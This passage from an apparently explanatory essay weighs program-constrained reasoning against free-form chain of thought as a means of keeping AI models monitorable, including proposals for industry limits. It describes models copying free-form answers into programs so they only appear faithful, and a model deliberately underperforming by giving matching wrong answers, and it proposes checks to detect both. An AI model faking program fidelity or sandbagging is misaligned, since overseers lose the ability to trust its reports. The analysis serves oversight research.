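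OpenAI has made other sacrifices for oversight. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external tool use, which it says takes significant computing power. These measures show that OpenAI is willing to spend money and give up convenience for oversight, but neither made the models' answers less accurate, so they don't refute the fourth premise.

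The argument that stronger models will make constrained designs uncompetitive is weak where it assumes that accuracy alone decides what people use. A hospital or court may prefer a system that answers less often but is right more often when it does. GPT-4 with a solver was such a system on FOLIO. It was slightly less accurate overall than free-form reasoning, but its definite verdicts were more reliable. A buyer may also need to recalculate a decision years later, which is easy with a stored program and its inputs. Such buyers could keep constrained designs in use without making them the standard way for frontier models to reason.

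A rule that binds every developer would remove the competitive penalty. In Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning. The European Union has taken a smaller step. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that under the EU's code of practice, developers file reports on monitorability with the EU's AI Office. These reports can alert the regulator to a decline in monitorability but don't by themselves prevent one.

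Pachocki later proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that perplexity is hard to compare between companies with different training data, and that it may miss gains from later training. It's also unclear whether rivals and developers of open models would agree.

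Even if they did, developers might not turn to programs. The example milestone in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Pachocki hopes to combine those monitors with monitors of a network's internal activity. If that worked, developers could keep free-form reasoning and its accuracy. Constrained designs therefore compete with other methods of oversight as well as with unconstrained models.

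### Constraining part of the reasoning

Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by constraining only the steps that determine the answer. The model can explore the problem freely, but a program must produce the final answer. Much of this is already standard for reasoning models, and reasoning in text first also improved GPT-4o's programs.

The danger is that the model solves the problem in its free-form reasoning and copies the result into the program, as some of the models studied by Amonkar and colleagues did. One possible check is to change an input and rerun the program. If Olivia starts with $30 instead of $23, the real bagel program returns 15, while a program consisting of `answer = 8` still returns 8. The check works only if someone can change the inputs separately from the rest of the code, and it doesn't detect a program that handles its inputs incorrectly.

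Where a task includes a judgment that nobody can formalize, the program can ask a model for that judgment alone. A system for travel expenses might contain these lines:

```python
if is_business_trip(letter):    # a model judges
    payment = miles * rate      # Python calculates
else:
    payment = 0
```

The program then calculates the payment from the mileage, the rate and one recorded judgment. A clerk who disagrees with the judgment can reverse it and run the program again. The judgment itself is as opaque as any other answer from a model, so only the calculation is faithful by construction. Li, Liang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid, which was more accurate on their 23 tasks than either Python alone or free-form reasoning. However, they used models of the GPT-3 era, and it is not clear that a reasoning model with an interpreter would benefit from the hybrid.

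Where to draw the boundary between code and model calls is also a matter of judgment. If `is_business_trip` is a separate call that sees only the letter, it is less exposed to outside influence but may lack context it needs, as with sub-questions answered separately. If enough of the work moves into model calls, the program becomes a single call to `decide_everything(letter)`, which has the form of a constrained design but none of the benefit.

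The other option is to let the model answer freely but require a checkable program beside the answer. The system releases the answer if the program's output matches it, and otherwise sends the problem to a person for review. Based roughly on GPT-4's results on GSM8K, the system would flag between 5.6% and 8.5% of problems, depending on how often the two methods gave the same wrong answer. At most 3.1% of released answers would be wrong, compared with 5.4% for free-form reasoning without the check.

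Checking a free-form answer against a program keeps the accuracy of free-form reasoning but takes extra computation and some human time. It works less well for tasks that are hard to express as programs, because a bad program can flag a good answer as wrong. A match shows that a stated procedure leads to the same result, not that the model used the program to find its answer. That is often what a user needs to know about a calculation, but it is little evidence of a model's motives.

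The check also depends on the two solutions being independent. ChatGPT tended to misread a problem in the same way each time it wrote a program, and a model that underperforms on purpose could give the same wrong answer in both solutions. A developer can have a different model write the program without seeing the first model's answer. The two models may still misunderstand a problem in the same way, especially if they were trained on similar data, but neither would control both solutions.
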